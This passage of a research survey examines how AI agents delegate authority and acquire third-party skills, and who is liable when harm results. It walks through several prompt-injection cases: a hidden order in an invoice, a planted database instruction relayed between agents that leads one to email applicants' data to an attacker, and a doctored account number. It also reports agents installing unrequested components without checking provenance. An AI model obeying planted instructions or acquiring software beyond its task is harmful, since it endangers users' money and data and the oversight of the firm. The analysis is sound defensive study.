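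A service that checks all three can tell that it is dealing with an agent, whom the agent works for and what limits apply. The user describes the limits in ordinary language, a model converts the description into formal rules, and the user reviews the result. In one example, the user allows access to directories for "projectAlpha" but not to financial folders, and the model writes a rule that blocks a folder named "financials2023". If the model misses another financial folder, the user has to catch the omission during review. South and colleagues left testing these translations to future work, so their proposal is more convincing about identifying agents than about limiting them.

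Tomašev and colleagues suggest building delegation tokens on two existing designs, Macaroons and Biscuits. Any holder can attenuate such a token by adding a restriction to it before passing it on, such as read-only access to one folder, and later holders can't remove that restriction. Ana's agent could add "only this invoice" to its mailbox token and give the result to the skill's helper, without anyone at the firm having to issue a new token.

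### Tracing access back to a person

Ibrahim and Li, who work at Huawei, keep most of this information outside the token. Their system stores delegations as links in a graph and works out the answer afresh whenever an agent requests access. The agent gets access only if three conditions hold:

1. A person has the permission under the organisation's existing rules.
2. An unbroken chain of valid delegations connects that person to the agent.
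3. The agent has an active session in a part of the organisation that covers the resource.

If someone deletes a link in the chain, the agents beyond it lose access at the next check unless another valid chain reaches them. In Ibrahim and Li's example, a document-reading agent opens a design document containing a hidden order to push code to production. The agent may try to obey, but the push fails because the agent was delegated only read access.

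Ibrahim and Li prove that every access the system gives an agent meets all three conditions, and that adding agents leaves people's own permissions unchanged. The proof limits agents' access less strictly in relation to other agents than in relation to people. A helper's access depends on its own session, so a helper with a company-wide session could open files that the calling agent could not. This would satisfy the theorem but break attenuation between the two agents. Ibrahim and Li acknowledge that each organisation has to define which scopes count as narrower than others.

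The extra checks usually add little delay. Ibrahim and Li compared an existing permission system with and without their addition, on synthetic data modelled on Google Drive and Slack with up to 786,000 stored relations. The median check took less than 7 milliseconds in all 13 cases. The mean check time was 1.01 to 2.20 times that of the existing system alone, because some checks on large graphs were slow. The experiments measured speed and memory, and didn't include attacks.

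### Budgets and parallel helpers

Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, define what a second agent may do when a first agent calls it:

- **Tools and memory:** only what both agents may use, T(1→2) = T(1) ∩ T(2).
- **Budget:** the smaller of what the first agent has left and the second agent's own cap.
- **Human approval:** required if the rules for either agent require it.

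They prove that the combined limits are never looser than either agent's own, and never stricter than the two sets together require. Intersecting the limits works well for agents on one company's platform. For outside suppliers, the intersection should cover only the access that the caller passes on. Otherwise, the currency service couldn't look up rates in its own database, because Ana's agent can't open that database.

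Narrowing each delegation isn't enough to limit total spending, because money is used up when spent, while many parties can share permission to read a file. Suppose the agent has 500 euros left and starts three helpers at once. It could give each a budget of 500, no more than its own, and together they could spend 1,500. Tripathi and colleagues therefore also require that the helpers' budgets, plus whatever the agent keeps for itself, add up to no more than what is left. The system has to reserve each helper's share before that helper starts.

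Retries cause a similar problem. If the bank doesn't respond in time, the agent may send the payment again, and the payee may receive the money twice. Zhou and Zhang note that a retry with the same identifier lets a service recognise the repetition. But if the agent makes a new plan after the delay and splits the payment in two, the identifiers no longer match. Withdrawing the agent's permission blocks the second attempt but doesn't cancel the first. Zhou and Zhang propose keeping the amount reserved until the service confirms what happened. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that reserves an amount against the agent's limits before issuing a credential that works only once.

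Tripathi and colleagues tested their system on 1,936 actions, of which 842 were unsafe. They compared it with a simpler system that checked only users' roles and a list of allowed tools.

| Result | Simpler system | Policy algebra |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions blocked, held or redirected | 565 of 842 (67.1%) | 798 of 842 (94.8%) |
| Safe actions blocked, held or redirected | 23 of 1,094 (2.1%) | 46 of 1,094 (4.2%) |
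| Tasks completed | 90.7% | 86.9% |
| Median time per check | 38 ms | 71 ms |

The comparison overstates the new system's advantage, because an action counted as unsafe if it broke one of the policy's rules, and the simpler system had no way to check several of them. The new system still allowed 44 unsafe actions, which Tripathi and colleagues attribute to wrong or missing facts, such as a mislabelled document or an incomplete description of a tool, rather than to mistakes in combining the limits. It caught all 104 attempts to gain access through a less restricted helper, but only 34 of 43 attempts to escape a sandbox or reach the network. Their proofs assume that the facts are right, so they don't cover a case where an account number has been changed.

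### Choosing what to delegate

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev and colleagues, Google DeepMind) also considers which tasks an agent should delegate, proposing a framework but reporting no experiments. The two most relevant properties of a task are *reversibility*, or how far someone can undo its effects, and *verifiability*, or how easily someone can check its result. Sending an email is harder to reverse than drafting one, so it calls for stricter limits. An agent can give a programming task with good automatic tests to a party it doesn't trust, but open-ended research is harder to verify and needs either a trusted party or expensive supervision. Under the framework, if nobody can check a task's result, the delegator should divide the task until each piece has a checkable result.

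In Ana's case, the agent can discard a bad reading of an invoice but may not be able to recover a payment, which is a good reason to put a check between reading the invoice and paying it. Dividing the task further won't always help, because an agent can't confirm from the invoice alone that a new account number is correct.

Tomašev and colleagues also worry about unquestioned compliance. In the study of organisations, a subordinate's "zone of indifference" is the range of orders they carry out without thinking. For current models, the paper argues, this zone includes any request that safety training and standing instructions don't rule out. A small misunderstanding can then pass through a long chain of agents because each finds its own order acceptable. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question a permitted request that looks odd in context. A new account number for a company that Ana's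 firm has paid for years would qualify. To avoid prompt fatigue, they want agents to save such questions for uncertain or serious cases. Without experiments, we can't easily know how well models would choose those cases.

### CaMeL

Limits on permissions leave open who decides how the agent uses them. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted text from changing the agent's plan. It builds on an earlier proposal by Willison to divide an agent's work between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

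1. A *privileged* model reads the user's request, but no untrusted content, and writes a short program that sets out which tools to call and in what order.
2. When the program needs a detail from an email or web page, a *quarantined* model extracts it. This model has no tools.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It labels each value with its sources and with who may read it, and tracks which values depend on which others.
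4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the operator's rules and allows or refuses the call.

Suppose an invoice contains a hidden instruction to forward Ana's mailbox to a stranger. The privileged model never reads the invoice, so the instruction can't add a step to the program. The quarantined model reads it but has no tool for forwarding mail. It can still return a false account number, and the program will then send the planned payment to the wrong account unless a rule in the fourth step prevents it.

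*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection attacks on agents that use tools, with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL was substantially more secure than several simpler defences, such as repeating the user's request after the outside text, with a fairly modest loss of usefulness.

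Skills fit this design awkwardly because they are third-party text meant to direct the agent's work. If the privileged model reads a skill, the skill's author can add steps to the program. If only the quarantined model reads it, the agent can use the skill's advice about interpreting a document but not its procedure. That might be enough for Ana's skill, which mostly explains how to read invoices, but a skill for deploying websites would lose most of its value.

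The interpreter checks each call only when the program reaches it, so a forbidden step at the end wastes all the work before it. CaMeLoT also checks the whole program before it starts. It converts the program into a finite set of states, then uses software called a *model checker* to search every possible path for one that breaks a rule. For example, Ana's firm could require her approval before any payment to a new account. If some path made such a payment without her approval, CaMeLoT would return that path to the privileged model, which could repair the program. The check simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

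### When agents pass text to one another

Peters-Gill and colleagues asked whether several agents are secure together if each one runs CaMeL. They built a system with a coordinating agent, a database agent and a notification agent, and asked it to send Julie a Slack message summarizing the job applicants. The database contained a planted instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

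The first two agents followed their programs. But the coordinator put the summary, including the planted order, into its written request to the notification agent. That agent's privileged model treated the whole request as instructions from its user and added a step that emailed the details to the attacker. Anthropic's constitution for Claude leaves a similar gap, as described earlier.

The remedy, *multi-CaMeL*, sends instructions and outside data to the next agent through separate channels, and the receiving agent's privileged model reads only the instructions. In tests with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The last improvement matters more than its size suggests, because the 0.2% applies to the attacks in that benchmark, and an attacker who knew about the gap could aim for it. Multi-CaMeL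 made the agents somewhat less useful, though the loss was modest for the strongest models. The researchers configured no rules about data, so the results cover attacks that change an agent's steps and don't show how well the system would stop a false value.

### Two harmless permissions

As in the earlier Slack example, Ana's agent has two permissions that can leak data when combined. It is allowed to read her mailbox and send requests to a currency service, so it can put a confidential email into a request. Attenuation doesn't prevent this, because the agent had both permissions from the start. Giving them to separate helpers may not prevent it either, because a helper that can only read mail can pass the text to one that can only contact outside services.

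Tracking the data works better. CaMeL attaches a list of permitted readers to text from the mailbox. The currency service isn't on the list, so the interpreter can refuse the request. But a strict rule would also block the currency code, which comes from an invoice in the same mailbox. The firm therefore has to permit some release of restricted data, which Zhou and Zhang call *declassification*. It might allow one three-letter currency code per invoice. A choice among about 180 codes can carry roughly seven bits of information, so a malicious skill could still leak a little with each request. Limiting the number of requests keeps the total leak small.

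### A permitted reader and a wrong number

Suppose the firm enforces every limit in the table for Ana's chain. The skill's helper can read one invoice and can't pay anyone. It returns the wrong account number, and the agent sends 480 euros to that account, as its own permissions allow. A signed delegation would be valid, the budget would cover the payment, and Ibrahim and Li's graph would trace the agent's access back to a person entitled to it. The skill's author had no permission to pay but still had authority over the payment, because the agent used the account number the helper returned. Tomašev and colleagues include a delegate that returns "subtly corrupted data" in their list of security threats.

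One reply is to track where the amount came from. A rule from Nikolaou and colleagues forbids a transfer if either the recipient or the amount comes from untrusted data. It would have stopped Ana's payment, but it would also stop every honest one, because the amount always comes from somebody else's invoice. The firm needs a way to let less trusted data influence a payment, which Zhou and Zhang call *endorsement*. Knowing the source of an amount doesn't show whether it is right, so the firm should endorse the amount only after an independent check.

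For the account number, that check is the comparison with the firm's supplier records described earlier. If the two numbers differ, somebody at the firm can call the payee on a telephone number already on file. The telephone number on the invoice is unreliable because whoever forged the account details could have changed it too. For the amount, the agent can compare the invoice with the purchase order.

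Zhou and Zhang's distinction between evidence and permission helps determine when a lookup is enough. If a user has allowed an agent to write to Alice, the agent can get her address from a trusted directory. An instruction in a document to copy in Bob is a proposal to add a recipient, which only someone with the right to approve recipients can accept. Similarly, the agent may look up a known payee's account, but accepting a new account needs approval. This is still true when a source can only answer "yes" or "no". If the agent asks the skill whether Ana has approved the account, a "yes" from the skill's script doesn't count as her approval.

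Independent checks take time, so a firm will want to reserve them for values that determine where money goes or who receives confidential data. Narrow permissions keep these values few. The skill's helper can affect a payment only through the payee, the amount and the account number it returns, and the firm can check all three. If the helper could also send mail and edit the supplier records, the firm would have to check those actions too, and it could no longer use the records as an independent source for its checks.

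## Who may decide that a component is acquired

Narrow permissions limit what the invoice skill can affect once installed, but they don't settle whether the agent should have installed it. Ana wanted an invoice paid, but she didn't ask for a skill or the four suppliers that came with it.

The *authority to acquire* a component is the right to decide to acquire it without asking anyone. This is separate from the authority to use a component. The firm could let Ana's agent use an installed skill a hundred times a day without letting it install anything. Each decision to use the skill affects one invoice, but the decision to acquire it affects every later invoice too, because it determines which supplier the firm relies on, with what access and for how long.

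Current software barely separates the two. According to Pandey and colleagues, installing a skill requires the user's approval only for copying the folder, and most skills don't declare their access in a form the user could inspect first.

### Necessary means and new subordinates

People who accept a job may usually do what the job requires. Section 188 of the Indian Contract Act, from 1872, allows someone acting for another person to take any lawful step necessary for the task. In one illustration, a man who runs a shipbuilding business for its owner may buy timber and hire workmen. By the same reasoning, an AI agent working for Ana may acquire text-recognition software when it can't read an invoice. If it had to ask her each time, it would save her little work, and she may have no opinion about such software.

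But the rule for a single task covers only what is necessary, and a skill is rarely necessary. The agent could have asked Ana to type in the payee, the amount and the account number. The shipbuilder has more freedom because he runs a whole business, and the Act lets someone in that position do whatever is usual in the business.

Timber and workmen are also different kinds of means. Timber stays the same after delivery, but if an agent installs a skill to pay an invoice, the skill's author can change the skill long after the invoice is paid. Installing a skill is therefore more like hiring a workman than buying timber. In one respect it gives up more control than hiring does, because workmen take instructions from the shipbuilder, whereas the skill's author gives instructions to the agent.

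The law is stricter about appointing people. An old maxim says that a delegate may not delegate further, since the principal chose this delegate and not whomever the delegate might choose. Section 2349 of the California Civil Code allows further delegation in only four cases, and even then the principal can forbid it:

| Exception | How it might apply to Ana's agent |
|---|---|
| The act is purely mechanical | It fits converting a file, but not deciding which number on a scan is the account number |
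| The agent can't do the act, and the other person lawfully can | It fits looking up today's exchange rate, but hardly fits scans that the agent merely reads badly |
| Local usage allows it | Coding agents install packages routinely, but an agent that pays bills can't point to a settled custom |
| The principal specially authorised it | Neither Ana nor her firm did |

Section 190 of the Indian Contract Act similarly makes exceptions for trade custom and for work that by its nature requires a sub-agent. The exception for custom is the most dangerous one to apply to AI agents, because a practice can become common among them before anyone knows whether it is safe.

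Under section 2351 of the California Civil Code, a lawfully appointed sub-agent represents the principal just as the original agent does. If the agent had no right to appoint the sub-agent, the principal "has no connection" with the sub-agent under section 2350. An unauthorised software skill, however, still runs with the firm's permissions, so a limit on acquisition has to take effect before installation.

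A skill isn't a sub-agent in law, but comparing it to one probably understates the need for care. Dykstra (2026) points out in *Accountable partial understanding* that institutions built their checks on delegation around people, who bear responsibility and often say when they are unsure. Anyone who can influence an agent's inputs may be able to steer it, whereas an outsider would have to deceive a human colleague to steer them.

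### What users notice

If Ana has to authorise every installation, the protection depends on her attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests were probably harmless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

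The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than most users. Anthropic also published the figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automated reviewer. However, independent surveys also found that inattention was common. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61%.

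Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to often approve something without close review (70%, compared with 43% of the others). The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, two factors that might make people both hear of more incidents and approve more. Developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were more careful about several sensitive actions, such as reading secrets.

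*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 practitioners about how they handled approval requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. Some looked mainly at the file name (32%) or at the command or title (25%). These are poor ways to judge an installation, because a harmful package can have an ordinary name. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

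Ana is not a developer, so a study of people outside the software industry may be a better guide to her behaviour. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), participants supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Participants who had to approve every action blocked those seven about 60% of the time. They did much better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because each prompt described the action in plain language and the session was short. They still let the agent buy a $25 airport lounge pass about a third of the time.

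People may judge a request better when it is concrete. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, though often they may have done so because they wanted a different approach, not because they saw a danger. A request to install the invoice skill should at least show Ana who publishes it, what it can access and what else comes with it.

### Approved lists

An organisation can decide once for all its agents by keeping a list of components they may install. An expert can then examine each component without the pressure of a pending task. Something outside the agent must enforce the list. *YUL* (2026) makes this point about coding agents, which are often told to prefer the latest stable release of a package but may not do so. Its remedy is a separate program that checks each package the agent declares and blocks outdated versions.

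The burden of using approved lists is poorly documented. Anthropic reports that one customer, Garner Health, made the automated reviewer the default for all 550 employees and no longer depends on hand-curated lists of permitted commands. That suggests the lists were a burden, but they covered commands rather than components, and the example comes from the company that sells the automated reviewer.

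If a firm approves fifty components, each gets one new version a month, and a review takes half an hour, the firm needs 25 hours a month to review the new versions. If it falls behind, its agents either wait or use old versions with known faults. *YUL*'s rule avoids old versions, but an agent that had to use the newest version during the TanStack attack could have been forced to install the malicious one.

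Lists also provide less control when their entries are too broad. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a permission prompt. Many of these rules allowed an interpreter such as Python, which can run nearly any program, including one that installs more software. A firm that wants to control acquisition therefore has to list components by source and version, and block the agent's other ways of downloading them.

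### What a registry listing implies

Allowing anything on a well-known registry would save the firm this work but could admit components that nobody has reviewed. Churilov (2026) explains in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* that anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and that neither registry reviews first-time uploads. Yan notes that no central authority checks whether the names and descriptions of MCP tools fully describe what the tools do. Some skill registries scan their listings, with the error rates described earlier.

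Even checking that a package exists can give false reassurance. Language models sometimes invent package names, and *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half the names invented by small, locally run models already existed on PyPI, as low-quality packages occupying the name or as lookalikes. Churilov found that larger models had suggested at least 23 names that once hosted malware, which the registries had since removed. A listing therefore shows little more than that somebody has taken the name, though a removal notice is useful evidence against a component.

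### How well agents choose

Churilov tested five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 on nearly 200,000 programming requests. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. An earlier study of models from 2023 and 2024 found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. All five newer models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models.

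This attack is called *slopsquatting*. It seems possible but still uncommon. Only 25 of the 2,282 invented names were registered within about six months, at least one of them with malware. The tests also didn't let models look anything up. An agent that searches the registry first should avoid most names that don't exist, but it could still choose a package an attacker has put there.

Agents also choose poor versions of real packages. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined 117,062 changes to the dependencies of popular GitHub projects. When agents added or updated a package, they chose a version with a publicly known vulnerability 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for people. A patched version was available for 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices. Over all changes, agents introduced 98 more vulnerabilities than they fixed,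 while people fixed 1,316 more than they introduced. The agents and people may have been doing different work, so the comparison doesn't prove that agents have worse judgement.

Agents rarely look at evidence of origin either. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (Shan, 2026) tested three models by asking them to install copies of research software. Most copies contained extra evidence, such as a signature, a build attestation or a bill of materials, and some of the signatures came from the wrong party. The agent opened any of this evidence before deciding whether to install the software in only nine of 1,920 trials, all with Claude Sonnet 5, and it never ran a command to verify any. In a small additional test of more capable models, the agent opened evidence before deciding in one of 194 trials, and in none of the 50 with Claude Fable 5.

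Shan also tried making the agent request approval for each command. This didn't help, but a script granted every request, so the result doesn't show what a careful person would have done. The task also didn't require verification, and agents might do better with explicit instructions. Still, a firm can't assume that an agent will check a signature just because the supplier provides one.

Other components can also influence the choice. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) found that an earlier favourable review could lead agents to accept installations they would otherwise refuse.

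A separate automated reviewer is more promising. In Anthropic's test, its reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. But those commands were clearly dangerous, whereas most installations look ordinary. So the reviewer may stop an agent from deleting a database but still let it install a skill whose next update will be harmful.

### Limits that shrink with understanding

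In October 2026, Dykstra argued that an agent's authority should depend on how well people understand what it is doing. The agent should have less authority to use a tool when there is less evidence about the tool's effects. The people accountable for the agent should decide in advance which actions it can take alone, which need review and which nobody may delegate to it. The agent can't set these limits at run time, because they are security decisions.

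Ana's agent knows the skill mainly through text that the skill's author wrote. If the agent could widen its own limits whenever it judged that it understood a component, a confident description might be enough to get the skill more access. Mateescu's *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* likewise argues that delegated authority should stay in proportion to the user's understanding, and that it shouldn't arise from default settings or broad consent. On that view, Ana's request to pay an invoice would not be permission to install whatever might help.

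The most serious objection is that people may be bad at setting limits in advance. Yan tested this with another group, who set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action before the simulated day began. They blocked only about 40% of the actions that went beyond the request, compared with 60% for people who were asked to approve or block every action and 54% for people who decided only on actions a model referred to them. The model had referred all seven of the actions that went beyond the request, so people in that last group approved nearly half of them.

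The rules themselves weaken the objection. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision. In this group, 148 unrequested actions went ahead, 133 of them because a participant approved them at the time. The "never" rules blocked all 31 unrequested actions they covered. Yan's experiment is therefore better evidence against postponing decisions than against making them early. It doesn't explain why this group approved more when asked. Perhaps writing the rules made participants feel protected, or perhaps the groups differed, since Yan recruited some of this group later without random assignment.

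A firm writing rules in March can't anticipate a skill published in June, whereas the agent can at least read it. But the firm can decide in March which facts will matter, and ordinary software can then check in June whether the firm has reviewed that version and whether the download matches the recorded hash. The agent may still have useful doubts about a component, and the firm can let it tighten its own limits, because a mistaken doubt usually causes only a delay, while misplaced trust could lose the firm its money.

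### Four grades for Ana's agent

The firm could give its agent one of four levels of freedom for each component:

| Grade | What the agent may do | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest | Name the component and explain why it would help, without running it | A listing is enough |
| Install in isolation | Run one fixed version in a sandbox for one task, then delete it | The sandbox holds, and the firm can check the result independently |
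| Install with narrower permissions | Keep that version for later tasks, with access only to what it needs | Someone independent of the supplier has reviewed the version and its dependencies, and it has worked well in isolation |
| Install freely | Choose, install and update the component without asking, with the session's permissions | The firm controls every new version, and could bear the worst harm the component might do |

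A suggestion should go to whoever maintains the firm's approved list, preferably in a batch with others. If it appeared as a prompt while Ana was trying to pay a bill, she would probably approve it. In the meantime, she can type in the invoice details herself.

Isolation lets the agent use an unfamiliar component before anyone has reviewed it. The firm's software would download the invoice skill, its package and its text-recognition model, then run them on one invoice without access to passwords or the network. The agent would then check the account number and the amount as described earlier. At this grade, the firm needs better evidence about the sandbox than about the skill. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, however, 82% were more willing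 to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment.

The firm can't put the currency service in a sandbox, because the service runs on its supplier's machine. If the firm has no second source to check the rate against, the agent should only suggest the service.

To keep the skill for later invoices, the firm would need a review of the exact version, including everything it installs. The firm should also test the skill on old invoices whose correct details it knows. After that, the agent could use the skill whenever it needed to, within the same narrow permissions.

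An updated component would lose this grade and go back to isolation. In Ana's case, the firm would test the new version on an old invoice from the company it has paid for years, and the altered account number would show up before the agent could send the 480 euros.

Free installation might suit a tool that the firm's own staff wrote, if they review each version before release and the payment system enforces its own limits. It would be hard to justify for a skill from a public registry, however good the skill's record, because its author can still publish a version that nobody at the firm has seen.

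## Who answers when an acquired component causes harm

Ana's firm had none of these controls when its agent accepted the update. Suppose the 480 euros went to the wrong person and cannot be recovered. In most legal systems, the firm still owes the real payee, so it has to pay again. It bears the whole loss unless it can make someone else share it.

"Responsible" can mean several things. A party has *causal responsibility* if its action or inaction helped cause the harm. The skill's author has it for publishing the wrong number, and the firm has it for letting the agent use that number unchecked. *Accountability* is the duty to explain and answer for an outcome. The firm owes the payee an explanation even if it did nothing wrong. *Liability* is the legal duty to pay for the outcome, and it can fall on a party that did not help cause the harm, such as an insurer.

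The agent is causally responsible because it sent the money. But it owns nothing, so it can't pay compensation. Its records may help someone else explain the payment, though the agent has no position to lose if the explanation is poor.

### Whoever accepts the component

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, argues that whoever accepts a component answers for using it. He bases this on Promise Theory, which describes systems as independent parts that can each promise only their own behaviour. A currency service can promise to return a rate, but it can't promise that Ana's agent will use it, because the agent could ignore the rate or compare it with another. The last party that has a choice therefore controls the outcome, which Burgess calls the *Downstream Principle*.

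Burgess applies this to each step in an agent's work. The company that runs the model answers for accepting a prompt and replying to it. The agent answers for acting on the reply and for using a tool, and it must reject any false results the tool returns. The agent's owner is ultimately responsible for all of this. Ana's agent didn't have to install the skill, accept the update or believe the new number, so on this view the firm answers for all three.

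Under this principle, the injured party knows whom to approach, and the firm has a reason to check results and to line up a second currency service in case the first fails. Nobody upstream could have compared the account number with the firm's own records.

Burgess gives the owner ultimate responsibility but still holds suppliers responsible for serious bugs and for failing to make their best effort to keep their advertised promises. Negligence by any party could shift the blame, and a complicated case may have no single culprit. Burgess also gives the end user "the final responsibility" for using the chain at all, without explaining how to divide that from the owner's. The firm seems a better candidate for responsibility than Ana, because it decided that the agent could install software without asking, whereas she only asked the agent to handle an invoice.

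Someone who could have refused a component isn't necessarily responsible for accepting it, because they may have had no way to detect the defect. A shopper can refuse a sealed tin but can't see that the food inside has spoiled. Similarly, some of the model backdoors described earlier are undetectable even to an expert with access to the model's weights.

### The case for charging suppliers

Suppliers can often prevent a defect with far less work than their customers can. If 2,000 firms use the invoice skill and each spends ten minutes checking a new version, the checks take about 333 hours in total. The author, who knows which lines changed, could do the same check once in ten minutes. Liability would give the author a reason to do that check.

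The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), starts from a similar idea. It states that only liability without fault can fairly apportion the risks of modern production. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, considers how to allocate duties along the chain from a model's provider to the organisation that deploys it, using principles such as control, foreseeability and benefit. The control principle favours assigning duties for a hosted model to its supplier, because only the supplier can examine or repair it. The case for this is less clear with a ten-line skill that any customer can read.

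It is also harder to hold the author of a free skill liable on grounds of benefit and foreseeability. The author earns nothing from Ana's firm and can't know whether the firm uses the skill to pay 48 euros or 480,000. Many such authors would probably stop publishing if they faced unlimited liability. Others publish anonymously, so a firm could win its case and still collect nothing.

Sometimes the operator can prevent harm more easily than the supplier can. The author is best placed to prevent a typing error, but the firm can catch wrong account numbers from every supplier by checking them against its own records. It seems fair for suppliers to answer for defects their customers couldn't see, and for operators to answer for skipping checks that only they could make.

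### Agents who appoint other agents

Suppose a bookkeeping company ran the AI agent for Ana's firm. The law of agency has an old rule for human agents who delegate. Under section 192 of the Indian Contract Act, an agent who properly appoints a sub-agent is responsible to the principal for what the sub-agent does. The sub-agent is responsible to the agent, and directly to the principal only for fraud or wilful wrong. The principal can therefore claim against the agent, who can then claim against the sub-agent.

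If the rule applied to software, the bookkeeping company would answer to Ana's firm for the skill. That suits the firm, which has never heard of the skill's author. But a sub-agent is a person who has agreed to act, while the skill's author only published some files and may not know the bookkeeping company exists. The AI agent that "appointed" the skill also isn't a legal person, so it can't owe legal duties to anyone.

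Neither difference helps the bookkeeping company much. If it promised to pay bills correctly, it usually can't excuse a wrong payment by blaming its own tools. Ana's firm has much the same claim whether the skill legally counts as a subordinate or as equipment.

It is less clear whether care in choosing the skill should be an excuse. Under section 195 of the Act, an agent who selects another agent for the principal must choose as prudently as an ordinary person would, and an agent who does so isn't responsible for the other agent's negligence. This rule seems right if the bookkeeping company recommends a currency service and Ana's firm signs up with it directly. But if the AI agent found the skill by itself, the client had no part in the choice, and the stricter rule of section 192 fits better.

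In the original case, Ana's firm runs its own agent, so there is no intermediary to hold responsible. The company that sold the agent would be an intermediary only if it had agreed to pay the invoices, rather than to supply software that can pay them.

### European rules on components

Three European laws deal with third-party components, but only the Directive gives an injured person a right to compensation.

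| Law | Main rule | When it applies | Open-source authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 25(4) | Providers of high-risk AI systems need written agreements with their suppliers | From 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems | Exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose model |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers must take care over the security of components they integrate | From 11 December 2027 for the main duties | Covered only if they supply the software commercially |
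| Product Liability Directive | Makers of defective products and components are liable without proof of fault | To products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Exempt if they act outside a commercial activity |

Under the AI Act as amended in July 2026, the provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with anyone who supplies a model, tool, service or other component for it (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 25*). The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. High-risk systems include AI used in employment, education and credit assessment. The rules for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but according to the National Law Review, the amendment moved the date for stand-alone systems to December 2027.

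An agent that pays invoices is probably not high-risk, but a new skill could make it so. If Ana's firm used a skill to make its agent rank job applicants, the firm might have changed the system's intended purpose. Under Article 25, the firm would then count as the provider, with all of a provider's duties. The original provider would have to hand over documentation and disclose known failure modes, unless it had clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

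Written agreements also depend on the two sides knowing each other. An agent that fetches a component halfway through a task has nobody to sign an agreement with. The open-source exemption removes this obstacle for many public skills, but also removes the supplier's duty to provide the information. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) observes that real supply chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the roles in the Act.

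The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security duties for makers of hardware and software. A manufacturer must exercise due diligence so that third-party components, including free ones, don't compromise its product. If it finds a vulnerability in a component, it must tell the maintainer, repair its own product and share any fix. It must handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. When attackers are exploiting a vulnerability, the manufacturer must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of it, and it must also inform affected users. The main duties apply from 11 December 2027, according to Wikipedia's *Cyber Resilience Act*.

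The due diligence rule plainly covers a text-recognition model that comes with the agent, but whether the rule covers one that the agent downloads later is less clear. The agent's maker could argue that it never integrated the downloaded model, and Ana's firm isn't a manufacturer, because it sells no software. The article on manufacturers' duties doesn't mention components that a product acquires by itself.

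Authors who don't monetise their open-source software are outside the Cyber Resilience Act, though organisations that provide long-term support for such projects have lighter duties if the software is intended for commercial use. Hosting software in an open repository doesn't in itself count as supplying it. Most skill registries could probably rely on that rule, but not those that sell skills.

### What the Product Liability Directive covers

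Under the Directive, software is a product whether it runs on the customer's machine or in the cloud. Information is not a product, and neither is source code by itself. A skill written in ordinary prose is hard to classify because it reads like a manual, which would be information, but an agent carries it out much as a computer runs a program. Courts will have to decide whether to treat such a skill as information or as software.

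A company can be liable for a skill it publishes for free. It is acting commercially if it uses the skill to attract customers to its paid service, or if it takes personal data in return and uses that data for more than improving the software. A hobbyist who shares an open-source skill is exempt, but a company that builds the skill into its own product can be liable for the hobbyist's mistake.

An injured person can claim the whole loss from either the maker of the product or the maker of the defective component. But the product's maker is liable for a component only if it integrated the component or consented to its integration. Merely making integration possible, or recommending certain brands, isn't consent. In the Directive's example, a television's maker is liable for defects in a video app that it presents as part of the television, even though buyers must download the app from another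 company's website. By analogy, a company that presents a marketplace's skills as part of its agent would be liable for them, while a company whose agent is merely able to download skills might not be.

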